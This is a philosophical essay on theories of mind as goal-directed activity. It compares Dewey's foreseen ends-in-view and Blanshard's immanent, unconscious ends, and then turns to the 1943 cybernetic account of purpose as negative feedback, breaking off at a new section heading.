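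The grades have no sharp boundaries. Dewey says that responses acquire mental quality "in the degree" that they are responses to the doubtful, and that there is no sudden jump from the organic to the intellectual. A deer that puts one hoof in the water and takes it out again is already doing something like what the hiker does. At the lower boundary, Dewey distinguishes a plant from a molecule of iron in *Experience and Nature* by the plant's tendency to restore its own pattern of activity, but Hauptli asks in the margin of his lecture notes whether Dewey has overlooked crystals.

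Suppose the smell of grass on the far bank pulls the deer forward and the noise of the water pushes it back with equal strength. The deer will stand still, but a cart pulled equally in both directions would too, so this doesn't show that the deer is responding to uncertainty "as such". To show that, we would want to see it do something that suits uncertainty in particular, such as listening or testing the bottom, and then crossing or leaving according to what it finds.

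Dewey recommends the definition partly because it unites emotion, will and thought. The hiker's fear is the immediate quality of facing an unsettled outcome, her determination is the tendency to push the situation towards the outcome she prefers, and her thinking is the search for what the trouble is. This account works well for fear and hope but less well for grief, which often begins once what has happened is no longer in doubt. Dewey says that elation and depression at a final moment refer back to an earlier time of suspense, but a sudden death may come without any earlier suspense.

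### Results, completions and ends-in-view

The theory so far explains how a creature can respond to what may happen, but not what it is to aim at something. *Aims in Education*, a chapter of Dewey's *Democracy and Education* (1916), approaches this through two examples. When wind blows sand about the desert, the grains end up in new positions. This is a result, but it doesn't complete anything that went before, and one arrangement is as good as another. Bees gather pollen, make wax and build cells. The queen lays eggs in the cells, and the bees seal them, keep them warm and feed the young when they hatch. Each step prepares for the next, so Dewey says the outcome can be called an end, although he doesn't think the bees intend it.

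This is a weaker sense of "end" than the one in which the walker's end is to reach the foot of the hill. By 1925, in *Experience and Nature*, Dewey was warning readers not to confuse the two. A musical phrase has a close, he says, but the earlier notes don't exist for its sake, and childhood doesn't exist for the sake of adulthood. The bees lack foresight. If they imagined the outcome in advance, they would have the main element of an aim.

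Dewey used the term *end-in-view* for a foreseen outcome that directs what someone is doing. In *Aims in Education*, he argues that such foresight makes people examine their circumstances for means and obstacles, suggests an order in which to do things, and lets them compare alternatives. In his example, if we know that stagnant water breeds mosquitoes and that they may carry disease, we can take steps to prevent the disease. A householder with a full rain barrel, for instance, might drain it, cover it or leave it alone. Draining it would get rid of the mosquitoes but leave her no water for her beans, so she would look for netting to cover it.

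In the contents list of *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey describes deliberation as "imaginative rehearsal". The householder tries out each course in imagination and sees how she likes the result, while a bad result can't yet harm her. The rehearsal draws on past experience. People first discover consequences by accident, and like some and dislike others. They can then imagine similar consequences following from acts they haven't done yet, and change or combine them. The rehearsal ends when an imagined outcome moves her to act.

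In *Human Nature and Conduct* Dewey says that a wish isn't enough for an aim. People must have dreamt of flying whenever they watched birds, he writes, but this remained a fancy until they studied how a creature heavier than air stays up. A fancy becomes an aim when someone takes a known sequence of cause and effect and starts assembling the causes. This is too strict if "known" means that the person has to be right, because an alchemist who heats lead with sulphur is still aiming to make gold. Dewey probably needs only that the person acts on a definite belief about what causes what.

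### Why an aim is a means

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argues that aims are means of directing activity, whereas people ordinarily think of an activity as only a means to its aim. People threw and shot before there were any targets, and then set up targets to make their throwing and shooting better. A sailor looks at the stars in order to steer, without sailing towards them. Even the port he is making for matters to his present sailing as a point where he will need to change what he is doing, and when he arrives he will start on something else. Dewey calls ends "redirecting pivots in action".

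Dewey even says that present action is not a means to a remote end. As stated, this is hard to believe, because a man with malaria takes quinine in order to recover, and his recovery is not a means to taking quinine more effectively. But Dewey's wording doesn't distinguish the *thought* of recovery from recovery itself. The man has the thought while he is ill and uses it to decide what to take and how often, so the thought is a means in exactly Dewey's sense. Recovery itself is still the end for which he takes the quinine.

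The distinction also lets Dewey deal with the puzzle about time. He too appeals to a present idea of the end, since the walker has her end-in-view from the start. Unlike earlier defenders of this reply, he treats the idea as a functioning part of the activity, which the walker can revise as she goes. If she sees from halfway down that the lower path is under water, the end she started with may no longer be worth having.

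This flexibility separates Dewey from James, whose Romeo has a fixed end and varies only the means. Dewey thinks that people who treat an end as fixed stop looking at what else their actions bring about. Someone who lies for a good cause may think only about the cause and ignore how lying usually affects trust. Dewey compares this to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it's larger than the mountain it hides. An outcome can also be very important without being an aim. A man's work may keep his family alive, but he doesn't ordinarily think about this while working.

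### How prediction serves control

In *Experience and Nature*, Dewey describes an end-in-view as a prediction that people can use as a plan.

1. She sees still water and takes it as a sign of mosquitoes.
2. She works out what would follow from each thing she could do: mosquitoes if she leaves it, dry beans if she drains it, neither if she covers it well.
3. She compares these outcomes and prefers the last.
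4. The thought of a covered barrel directs what she does next, which is to measure the rim and cut the netting.
5. A fortnight later she checks. If there are mosquitoes anyway, she looks for another source, finds a blocked gutter, and changes her plan.

Most of the predictions in this sequence are conditional. They concern what *would* happen if she did one thing or another, and at most one of the alternatives can come about. If she succeeds, the outcome that worried her never occurs, but that doesn't make her prediction that leaving the barrel open would bring mosquitoes false. Similarly, the child's keeping his hand away from the flame doesn't make him wrong about it. An astronomer, by contrast, predicts an eclipse that will happen whatever she does. Her prediction gives her no control over the eclipse, although it may help her decide where to stand.

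By "control" Dewey means making events take one turn rather than another, which is broader than holding a variable at a certain value. His explanation of how foresight helps with this is convincing for the householder, because she has several possible actions and time to compare them. It does not settle how much control is possible without any foresight, as when the walker keeps to her path in fog.

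### The argument

Assembled from these works, Dewey's argument for connecting mind with foreseen consequences is roughly this:

1. A living thing lasts only if what it does now prepares the conditions for what it does later.
2. Its surroundings are partly helpful and partly dangerous, so the same situation may turn out well or badly depending on what it does.
3. So which act is the right one depends on consequences that don't exist yet.
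4. Those consequences can't direct the act themselves, so something present has to stand in for them.
5. Present things stand in for them when the creature treats the things as signs of what would follow from its acts.
6. To have a mind is to let such signs settle what one does when it is doubtful what to do.
7. So a creature has a mind to the degree that it acts in this way.

Lines 1 to 3 are plausible and rest on ordinary biology. Line 4 is true of the householder, but the hen shows that it doesn't hold for everything that acts suitably. Her sitting leads to chicks, but she may have only an inherited disposition to sit when she feels eggs, with nothing in her that stands for chicks. Dewey accepts this about well-developed instincts and habits, and psychologists have since devised experiments to tell a habit from an act that depends on knowing its result. So the first five lines show why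 foreseeing consequences is valuable where instinct and habit fail, but not that a creature which copes well must be foreseeing anything.

The argument therefore depends mainly on line 6, a definition that Dewey defends in *The Supremacy Of Method* by comparing it with its rivals. Philosophers usually begin with sensations, images and states of consciousness, and use them to explain how people find things out. Dewey thinks they are using something obscure to explain something anyone can observe, such as the hiker probing the river. His definition also places mind within nature, since it needs only an organism, its surroundings and a certain way of acting.

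These are good reasons for studying minds in this way, but weaker reasons for saying that a mind is nothing more, because what is easiest to observe about a thing may not be all there is to it. Dewey is also more open to counterexamples than James, who offered only a mark of mind. Because Dewey says what mind *is*, one clear case of a mind that isn't dealing with anything doubtful would count heavily against him. The bather in the sun may be one such case. Blanshard, who thought that thinking aims at understanding rather than a practical result, would offer a mathematician as another.

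### Animals and infants

Dewey's own work raises a difficulty about which creatures pass the test. In 1929 he treats hesitant, wary behaviour as enough for some mental quality, and the deer at the river seems to qualify. But in *Experience and Nature* he says that complex animals have feelings without knowing they have them. Their activity is "psycho-physical" but not mental, because they are "not aware of meanings". Mind appears when a creature with feelings comes to share a language with others. This excludes the deer and also babies, apparently including any child who learns that a flame means pain before learning to talk.

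Dewey is unlikely to have changed his mind by 1929. He published a second edition of *Experience and Nature* that year, and according to *Experience and Nature, 1925 edition*, a note on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's website, the only real difference is in the first chapter. The passage about animals is in the seventh, so Dewey republished it in the same year that he published the graded account.

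Dewey could reply that animals without language still have a form of anticipation. He says that when an animal responds to something at a distance, it is in effect predicting a later contact. A fox that crouches when it sees a rabbit is getting ready for something that hasn't happened. *Dewey and the Emergence of the Mind*, which follows the argument of the 1925 book, likewise describes mind as a set of meanings whose appearance depends on organic and psycho-physical activities. So language transforms something that is already there. Once a person can name hunger, for example, they can recognise the unpleasant feeling as a need for food and think about where to get some.

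In the 1929 chapter, Dewey also gives symbols a more limited role. He says that an organism's dealings with its surroundings become *intelligent* when, with the development of symbols, they are directed towards anticipated consequences. On this account, language could be required for the highest grade in the table but not for the one below it, so the deer would have a mind of a sort and the hiker would also have an intellect.

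This is probably the best way to reconcile the two books, but it requires Dewey to give up his 1925 use of the word "mental", and it makes the burnt child hard to classify. Either the light means pain to him before he can speak, in which case some meanings don't depend on language, or the 1896 article used the wrong word for what he learns. Dewey could say that the child has a sign but doesn't know that it's a sign. That is a real difference, since adults can say "flames burn" and wonder whether this one will. But either way, the child's hand stops because of what would have happened next. In a theory that defines mind by foreseen consequences guiding action, this seems to be what should count. Dewey's definition can't settle whether creatures without language can also compare several possible outcomes, which is a question for experiments.

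### Whose doubt is it?

Bertrand Russell objected that doubt belongs to the doubter and not to the situation. Suppose two people reach the river. One grew up beside it and knows that it is waist-deep at this point, while the other has never seen it. The river has the same definite depth for both, but only the stranger is in doubt, so it is natural to say that the doubt is in her.

The objection threatens Dewey's claim that his definition of mind mentions only what anyone can observe. If doubt is a private state of mind, then "response to the doubtful" defines mind in terms of something mental, and we would have to know that the deer has a mind before we could say it was in doubt.

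Dewey argues against this view in the 1929 chapter, where he attributes it to modern philosophy in general. He says that some things in nature really are indeterminate, and that modern thinkers came to regard doubt as merely subjective because Newton's physics led them to think the rest of nature was completely settled. He also says that if doubt were wholly in the mind, purely mental processes should be able to remove it. In fact people have to act. Scientists build instruments and alter experimental conditions, and the hiker has to put her stick in the water.

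This second argument doesn't work. If I don't know my neighbour's name, the ignorance is entirely mine, but I can't remove it by thinking harder. I have to ask him, and asking doesn't change his name. Similarly, the hiker can use the stick to find out how deep the river is without changing its depth. Russell can agree that people remove their doubts by investigating the world.

Dewey's argument is stronger when he separates doubt from the *feeling* of doubt. A hiker who has had a few drinks may feel certain that she can wade across the river, but that doesn't show that she can. Dewey traces jumping to conclusions and wishful thinking to the habit of treating a feeling of certainty as if it were a settled situation. But Russell could accept this too, and say that the certainty is in the hiker even though the danger is in the river.

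Dewey's best answer depends on what he means by a situation. He says that situations are doubtful or settled "in and through the actual interactions of the organism and the environment". A situation therefore includes the river, a particular person who wants to cross it, and what she can see and do. The local and the stranger are in different situations on the same bank. Whether the stranger's situation is unsettled depends on both her and the river, and it isn't a private fact about her feelings. We can describe it without mentioning doubt, using facts that an observer could also establish about a deer: she has tendencies to go forward and to go back, either could turn out badly, and nothing she has yet perceived would lead her to the better one.

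This answer removes the circularity, which is what the criterion of mind most needs. It doesn't support the stronger claim that nature itself is indeterminate wherever somebody is in doubt. Whether the hiker will reach the other side may really be open until she acts, but the depth of the river is already fixed. The same is true when a historian asks which of two kings ordered a murder. Her situation may be unsettled in Dewey's sense, because she has a chapter to write and her documents conflict, but the fact she is in doubt about was settled centuries ago.

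## Brand Blanshard: ends that guide thought without being foreseen

In *The Nature of Mind*, Brand Blanshard (1941) defined mind by the pursuit of ends, but denied that whoever pursues an end must be aware of it. Dewey's householder can say that she wants a rain barrel without mosquitoes, but someone trying to understand why a theorem is true can't describe her goal as fully, because if she could, she would already understand it. Blanshard thought that all thinking is partly like this.

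### Sorting the cases first

Blanshard says that most people mean consciousness by "mind". He agrees that everything conscious is mental but doubts that everything mental is conscious. A friend of his once went to bed puzzled about the proof of a geometry theorem. In the morning he found the proof on his bedside table in his own handwriting, although he clearly remembered leaving the problem unsolved. Blanshard concludes that the man got up in his sleep and wrote it down. If so, it seems odd to deny that a mind did the work just because the man wasn't aware of doing it.

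Blanshard could have settled this by defining "mental" as he liked. He prefers to sort the clear cases first and make the definition fit them. His list includes a philosopher philosophising, a householder making a budget, a poet composing awake or asleep, an infant crying for the moon, a dog sniffing at a hole and a bee hunting nectar. We are less sure about the last few, he admits, but he doesn't think we would call any of them totally mindless. His argument from the list is roughly this:

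1. Wherever we recognise mind, we find the pursuit of ends.
2. Where nothing pursues an end, we find no mind.
3. Often an end guides the process although nobody consciously holds it.
4. So the feature that all these cases share can't be conscious purpose. It must be control by an end that may be *immanent*, meaning that it governs the process without being conscious.
5. So mind is process under the control of such ends, and it is present to the degree that they are in control.

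The walker lying in the sun is a problem for line 2, because the walker feels warm but isn't pursuing anything. Blanshard thinks every mental process is fundamentally a kind of striving, but he spends the paper defending this claim about thinking, where he expects the most resistance, and says little about feeling.

Line 3 is unusual. The householder knows exactly what spending limit she wants to keep to, which seems to count against it. But if we ask why she wants to save, and then why she wants what the savings are for, she will soon run out of answers. Blanshard doesn't conclude from this that her choices are unguided, since a saint may judge very reliably what to do and still give a poor account of the ultimate good.

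The case of the sleeping geometer supports line 3 less well than it seems to. He may have woken, worked out the proof and forgotten doing so. Even if he slept throughout, he had gone to bed wanting to prove that theorem, so he had once been aware of the end. The case shows at most that someone can go on reasoning towards an end after he has stopped thinking about it, not that an end can guide someone who has never thought of it.

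Blanshard finds better evidence in an old Greek puzzle. If a man seeking the truth knows what he wants, he has it already, and if he doesn't know, he won't recognise it when he finds it. The Greek answer was that he knows in general what he wants but not in detail. Blanshard accepts this answer but finds it incomplete. He asks how so vague an end can control a search so precisely, and whether even the general end has to be conscious. People drawing the conclusion of a syllogism often don't notice the logical form they are following, and can state it only afterwards. Blanshard similarly remarks in his 1939 book that a schoolboy taking his first lessons in arithmetic would give a very poor account of the mathematical ideal.

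Blanshard could hardly make foresight a requirement, because he thinks most animals lack it. In *The Nature of Thought*, Blanshard (1939) writes that an animal "expressly anticipates no future", though it has a kind of judgement, desire and inference. A dog that pines for his master is affected by the present emptiness of the house and doesn't think of the master somewhere else. If dogs could do that, Blanshard argues, they would scheme and plan in ways they never do. People have what he calls *free ideas*, explicit thoughts that don't depend on what they are sensing at the time. But even people rely on something less explicit when they see the front of a house and take it to have a back, usually without thinking about the back.

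### How Holmes differs from Watson

Blanshard tests his theory on a detective, who gathers evidence, forms a hypothesis and then checks it. Suppose Holmes and Watson enter a library where someone has died. Watson lists the colour of the curtains, the number of chairs and the contents of the dead man's pockets. Holmes records less, but he notices that one shelf has no dust on it, which Watson would never have thought to record.

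James called this ability sagacity. Blanshard denies that experience alone explains it, because some people with a lot of experience fail where others with very little succeed. He says a more exacting ideal of relevance guides Holmes, although Holmes probably couldn't define it. Similarly, a schoolboy looking at a large red triangle can see that the straightness of its sides matters to its geometry and that its size and colour don't. He doesn't need to compare hundreds of triangles first.

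The next stage is the hypothesis. According to Blanshard, James holds that a good reasoner is someone to whom many analogies occur, good and bad, and who then chooses among them. Blanshard replies that if the analogies come at random, this isn't reasoning. But if they are all relevant, he argues, they share the connection the reasoner is looking for, and it would be a strange coincidence if that connection played no part in bringing them to mind.

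James can answer Blanshard, because a suggestion can be neither random nor guided by an end. Someone rearranging the letters H, T, R, A and E to make a word will probably try "TH" long before "HT", because she has seen "TH" so often. Her past experience makes some combinations more likely to occur to her, so an end doesn't have to select them. Blanshard's remark that experienced people can fail doesn't refute this, since two people may learn different things from the same experience. But he is right that James's account is incomplete. Everything resembles everything else in some way, so a theory of reasoning by similarity has to explain why the useful resemblances come to mind.

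Blanshard thinks the last step, checking the hypothesis, is the clearest case of an immanent end. Any test requires a standard. Holmes can tell that one explanation leaves something out and that another is complete, so he must have some standard of proof, whether or not he can state it.

### Can a logical relation help to cause a thought?

Someone who hears that Brown is older than Smith may go on to think that Smith is younger than Brown. Blanshard says that the second thought occurs partly because the first proposition implies the second. He knows the objection that logical relations are timeless and so can't make anything happen. He replies that the form of a sonnet is timeless too, but it controls which words a poet chooses when he has it in mind.

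Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, attacked this claim in a longer criticism of Blanshard's rationalism. Nagel (1947) first points out, in *Sovereign Reason*, that people draw conclusions that don't follow from their premises and miss conclusions that do. He adds that if one person works out a conclusion and another reaches it by luck, the premises imply it equally in both cases. So Nagel denies that the implication is any part of what causes a person to reach the conclusion.

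These examples prove less than he thinks. Blanshard claims only that, when a reasoner is really following the logic, the implication is *one* of the conditions that determine what she thinks next. Similarly, ice on a step can be part of the reason one visitor fell, even if another crossed it safely and a third fell for a different reason.

Nagel's next point is better. He accuses Blanshard of confusing "the thought of a necessary relation with the necessity of a thought". If Brown is older than Smith, Smith must be younger than Brown, but someone can think that Brown is older and fall asleep before thinking that Smith is younger. The necessity holds between the propositions, while the order of her thoughts is contingent and probably depends on many physiological factors.

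Blanshard had two replies, both of which Nagel quotes. The first is that what a thought is about affects what follows it, and in explicit inference we can largely see why one thought follows another. The second is that if necessity plays no part in inference, no argument can establish anything, because people would be moved only by causes and never by reasons. Nagel grants that the content of a thought matters, but says it doesn't follow that logical relations between contents matter too. He answers the second reply by saying that a person can think of a premise, notice that it implies a conclusion, and accept the conclusion because he noticed this. Such a person is moved by reasons, even though each step might have failed to occur.

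Nagel seems right that the sequence isn't necessary, but his own account still gives Blanshard some support. If the man notices the implication, he presumably does so partly because it is there. Noticing it also can't fully explain why he draws the conclusion. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that a reasoner who accepts a premise, and accepts that it implies a conclusion, might still demand a further premise that these two together imply the conclusion, and then another, without end. At some point she has to draw the conclusion without consulting another rule. This is close to what Blanshard noticed about syllogisms, but it doesn't show that the rule is an *end*, since a pocket calculator also conforms to the rules of addition without consulting them.

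### What would satisfy thought

A detective's practical problem is over once the police have arrested the right man, but Blanshard says someone who wanted to understand the crime could still ask "Why?" at a hundred points, and then again about each answer. In his view, only a system that leaves nothing out, and in which every part makes every other part necessary, would fully satisfy thought. He admits we probably never find one. Even Euclid's geometry falls short, since its postulates are unproved and none follows from the others.

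In *The Nature of Thought*, Blanshard distinguishes two ends of thinking. The *immanent* end is the satisfaction of seeing things as parts of such a system, and the *transcendent* end is reality itself, which thought is trying to reach. "Immanent" here means "within thought", not "unconscious". An astronomer who finds a planet off its predicted course wants a theory that makes sense of the discrepancy and is also true of the planet. In *“The Nature of Thought” (1939)*, a reader's essay on the book, Goode says that Blanshard connects the two ends by treating an idea as its object partly realised. On this view, to think about the planet is to have begun to grasp it, and complete understanding would be the planet itself fully present to thought.

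A thinker might achieve one of these ends without the other. A good detective story is coherent, but the murder it describes never happened. Blanshard answers that reality is itself a completely ordered system, so a thinker who makes her beliefs both more orderly and more comprehensive also brings them closer to reality. He can add that the story is coherent only if we ignore other things we know, such as that somebody made it up.

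Much of Nagel's essay attacks this picture of reality. He argues that many characteristics are logically independent of one another, so even an infinite mind would find some facts that just happen to be so. Blanshard held that characteristics seem independent only when we consider them apart from the things that have them. Red hair, for example, is connected with the structure of the hair and with a person's whole constitution, so nobody can know it fully without knowing about them. Nagel replies that these connections are causal, and that Blanshard hasn't shown that a cause logically implies its effect. This criticism seems fair, and it means the end Blanshard assigns to thought may be impossible to reach.

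People can pursue impossible ends, as those who tried to square the circle did for centuries, but they knew what they were trying to do. Blanshard's thinkers mostly don't, so he needs another reason to say that they are seeking the complete system and not something more modest. He relies on the fact that one can always ask another "why?", which isn't enough. One can also always count one higher, but a woman counting her eggs isn't trying to reach the largest number. Blanshard might reply that she has finished when she gets to twelve, whereas the detective who stops at the arrest has left things unexplained. The detective has left things unexplained, but it doesn't follow that he was trying to explain them. Nagel makes a similar point about red hair. A woman choosing clothes to go with hers, a geneticist and a physicist who studies colour have different problems, and there is no reason to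 assume that these are parts of one large problem.

### Against behaviourism

Behaviourists hold that psychologists can study the mind adequately by studying what the body does. Some presented this as a rule of method that took no side on whether consciousness exists. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, a debate with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Blanshard (1967) argued that they could not stay neutral, because if conscious events are distinct from bodily events, a method that ignores them leaves out part of the mind. The method is therefore adequate only if mental behaviour *is* bodily behaviour. He credited both Skinner and John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, with the courage to draw this conclusion.

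*The Nature of Thought* examines several theories of what an idea is, including the theory that it is a piece of behaviour. Goode reports that the common complaint against them is that none explains how an idea can give us knowledge of its object. Blanshard's case against the theory that ideas are mental images illustrates this problem. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton asked his correspondents to picture that morning's breakfast table. Some reported an image as bright as the real scene, but most of the men of science he first asked said that mental imagery was unknown to them. Blanshard then imagines two scientists who have had breakfast together. One recalls the menu in vivid pictures and the other in images of words. Their images differ, but they are thinking of the same breakfast, so the thought can't be the image. This argument also counts against James's explanation of why he avoids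 the rattlesnake, if that explanation requires pictures of the bite.

A similar argument works against the simplest kind of behaviourism. If one scientist recalls the breakfast while muttering "kidneys" and the other while licking his lips, neither movement can be the thought of that breakfast. A behaviourist can answer that the thought is a set of dispositions, such as being ready to say "kidneys" if someone asks. He can also point out that when Blanshard's friend solved his problem in his sleep, the only evidence that the friend had been thinking was what he had written.

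Blanshard can accept that the writing is the evidence of the thinking and still deny that it is the thinking. His theory of inference gives him a further reason to deny it. If the friend wrote the last line because the earlier lines implied it, a description of his movements leaves out why that line came next. Blanshard therefore says that there can be no natural science of the mind, since descriptive psychology "knows nothing" of how a logical end works. His conclusion depends on the disputed claim about implication, and even if that claim is true, a psychologist could surely study when people follow an implication and when they miss it.

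### Against thought as an instrument

Blanshard describes pragmatism as the theory that thought is an instrument for reaching practical ends, and that success in reaching them is therefore the measure of truth. He thinks we have to ask what would bring thinking to rest, and that we can answer this only from within the activity of thinking.

Blanshard says that a geometer isn't satisfied with a theorem until he has connected it with the postulates of his system, and that usefulness has nothing to do with it. To make this case against Dewey, he needs examples of people who want to understand something that gives them no practical problem. A carpenter, for instance, can make a right angle by marking off lengths of three, four and five feet on a string and pulling it into a triangle. The method has never failed him, but he may still wonder why it works. A proof would give him what he wanted,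 even though it wouldn't make his corners any squarer.

Dewey can fairly reply that the carpenter's puzzlement is itself a doubtful situation, which the proof settles. He never said that all thinking must end in practical work. In *How We Think*, he says that reflective thought aims at belief, and that in reflection each idea determines the next "as its proper outcome". Blanshard could agree with both points. But if finding a proof counts as a practical success merely because someone wanted one, it is no longer clear what Dewey denies when he says that thought serves action. Blanshard seems right that people sometimes think in order to understand, but the carpenter example doesn't support the stronger claim he needs, that thought aims at understanding even when someone is only trying to remember where she left her keys.

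### The elm shoot

Blanshard still has to explain how an end can control anything before it exists. He rejects the assumption that only what is already actual can make a difference, and borrows from Aristotle the idea of something potential becoming actual. His example is a green shoot coming out of the ground. When we call it an elm shoot, we describe it by what it is going to be. If we thought of it only as a pattern of cells with no direction of growth, Blanshard says, we would understand less about what it is now. By contrast, we can understand a ball of putty fully without knowing what anyone will make of it.

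Blanshard also says that what is going to exist helps to determine how it comes about. This answer to the puzzle about time is best understood as an appeal to a present tendency, not to a future tree acting on the shoot. He speaks of a drive that is present in the shoot all along. And a shoot that a deer eats before it can become a tree was still an elm shoot, so something about the shoot or its origin must have made it one. A biologist would now describe the tendency by explaining how the shoot's genes and cells regulate its growth. If that description is complete, the tree may not be an additional cause, and referring to it may just be a convenient way to identify the tendency.

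The example creates a worse problem for his definition of mind. If mind is process under the control of an immanent end, and the growth of an elm shoot is such a process, the shoot has a mind. Blanshard partly accepts this. He says that at its lowest level mind dwindles into mere life, which is "incipient mind". That fits his view that mind comes in degrees, but it conflicts with his method. He set out to find a feature that is present *only* where we recognise mind, and he promised to fit the definition to the natural classification. Most people would call an elm shoot mindless at least as confidently as they would call the sleeping geometer's work mental, yet Blanshard kept only the judgement about the geometer.

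Blanshard could have excluded plants by making the ability to test one's own results part of the definition. He says that testing requires a standard. Holmes can reject his own hypothesis because it leaves something unexplained, but an elm that grows crooked doesn't reject its shape. But this condition might also exclude the bee and the infant crying for the moon, which are on his list.

### Does an unforeseen end explain anything?

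The claim that Holmes notices the right things because he has an ideal of relevance isn't empty, although it leaves unexplained how the ideal works. It may sound like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a power to cause sleep, since we seem to know about the ideal only from the noticing. Blanshard can reply that the same ideal is also supposed to explain which hypothesis occurs to Holmes and when he stops. It also leads us to expect that he will be dissatisfied with a neat solution that ignores the clean shelf, even if he can't immediately say why. If he were perfectly content with that solution, we would have reason to doubt that he had the ideal.

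Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and feel that "a red big ball" is wrong, though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. The rule limits what a speaker says while she pursues some end, such as getting her ball back, but following the rule is not itself her end. Most of Blanshard's observations about inference show that people have unstated standards like this one. He tends to treat each standard as an end, which makes it easier for him to conclude that thought is moving towards one distant goal.

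Blanshard also moves too quickly from ends that nobody is *conscious of* to ends that nothing *represents*. The geometer presumably still had the theorem in his memory while he slept, just as people still know their own addresses when asleep. Because something in him represented what he wanted, we can explain how it guided him much as we would if he had been awake. Nothing in the elm shoot has to represent a tree. Blanshard's psychological examples make unconscious ends believable, but the elm he uses to make sense of them is an example of an unrepresented end, and he gives no separate argument that any thought has an end of that kind. The complete system of knowledge would have to be such an end for most people, since they have never had any idea of it.

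Blanshard thought philosophers were wrong to ignore unconscious ends when psychologists found them so useful. He imagined a psychologist saying that people behave *as if* such ends controlled them, and that it's up to philosophers to make sense of this. But habits, stored memories or error-correcting mechanisms could each produce this behaviour, and we can't tell from the "as if" description which of them is responsible.

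### Where the three philosophers part

| | James | Dewey | Blanshard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the creature foresee the end? | Yes. Its idea of the end helps to produce the act. | Yes, if it has an aim, though it can revise the aim on the way. | No. An end can guide someone who has never thought of it. |
| Is thought for the sake of action? | Yes. | Yes. People think in order to deal with doubtful situations. | No. Thought aims at understanding, whether or not this is useful. |
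| Does the test give evidence of mind or say what mind is? | Evidence. It picks out the acts that express a mind. | It says what mind is. | It says what mind is. |

James's answer to the second question comes from the chapter on reasoning in the *Principles*, where he writes that his thinking is always for the sake of his doing. Dewey's answer is more complicated than it appears in the table, because he counts inquiry as a kind of action and thinks people can come to value it for its own sake.

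The disagreement between James and Blanshard about foresight reflects a deeper one about where ends come from. James thought nothing is an end until a conscious being wants it. Blanshard thought living things were already developing towards ends before any of them was conscious, and that human consciousness is a stage this process has reached.

James and Blanshard would also respond differently to a seemingly mindless thing that passed their tests. For James it would be only an exception, but Blanshard would have to change his definition or accept that the thing had at least the beginnings of a mind, as he accepted in the case of the elm.

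## Goal-directed behaviour without foresight: feedback and persistence

An error-correcting mechanism might explain some of what Blanshard explained by unconscious ends. Engineers had long built such mechanisms, and during the Second World War some of them began to call their machines purposeful. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to an anti-aircraft device that Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build. It was meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard, classifying the behaviour of animals and machines together.

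### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, look at what goes into an object and what comes out of it, and ignore how it works inside. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so the stone rolling down the hill is behaving. They then divide behaviour in stages, which the table presents as questions. Only behaviour that gets a "yes" goes on to the next question.

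| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? (active or passive) | A running cat | A thrown stone, or a bird soaring on the wind |
| Can we interpret what it does as directed to a goal? (purposeful or random) | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? (feedback or non-feedback) | An amoeba moving towards a source | A snake striking at a frog |
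| Does it act on where the goal is going to be? (predictive or non-predictive) | A cat running to where a mouse will be | The amoeba, which just follows the source |

Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, but defend it with the example of voluntary action. A woman who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, and doesn't choose which muscles to contract. They call this a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. This is an odd defence for a method that ignores what happens inside the object, because the woman knows what she chose without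 watching her arm.

*Feedback* here means correction by the margin of error, the difference between the object's present state and its goal. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains this with a toilet tank. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The incoming water lifts the float, which closes the valve. This is *negative* feedback, because the effect opposes the change that started it. In *positive* feedback the effect adds to the change, as when a microphone too near a loudspeaker produces a howl.

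The tank can refill without its future full state causing anything in the present. Low water opens the valve, and each later step follows from the one before. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because it had been defined to include causes that come after their effects, so they redefined it as behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

The snake's strike is harder to classify. It is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct, so the paper lists it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal has to start a purposeful movement but need not guide it afterwards. The strike meets this condition, but another of the paper's examples does not: a machine set to hit a shining object although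 it is insensitive to light. The machine never receives a signal from the light, and it seems more natural to say that the purpose belongs to whoever aimed it.

Feedback can also fail through overcorrection. If a machine chasing a light turns too far, it may turn back even further to correct the error, and its swings grow until it misses the light. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This was a conjecture, but physiologists could test it, unlike most earlier theories of purpose.

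Predictions can be of different orders. The cat has to predict only the path of the mouse. Someone throwing a stone at a running animal has to predict the paths of both the animal and the stone, and using a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order. According to the paper, a bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict at all, because smell provides only spatial information. The paper suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in how high an order of prediction they can make.

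If the mouse turns, the cat will be running towards a place where the mouse never arrives. The cat's behaviour therefore depends on something that, like a prediction, can be wrong. The amoeba's behaviour doesn't, but the paper still calls it purposeful. The paper treats foresight as a refinement of purpose that some creatures and machines have.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

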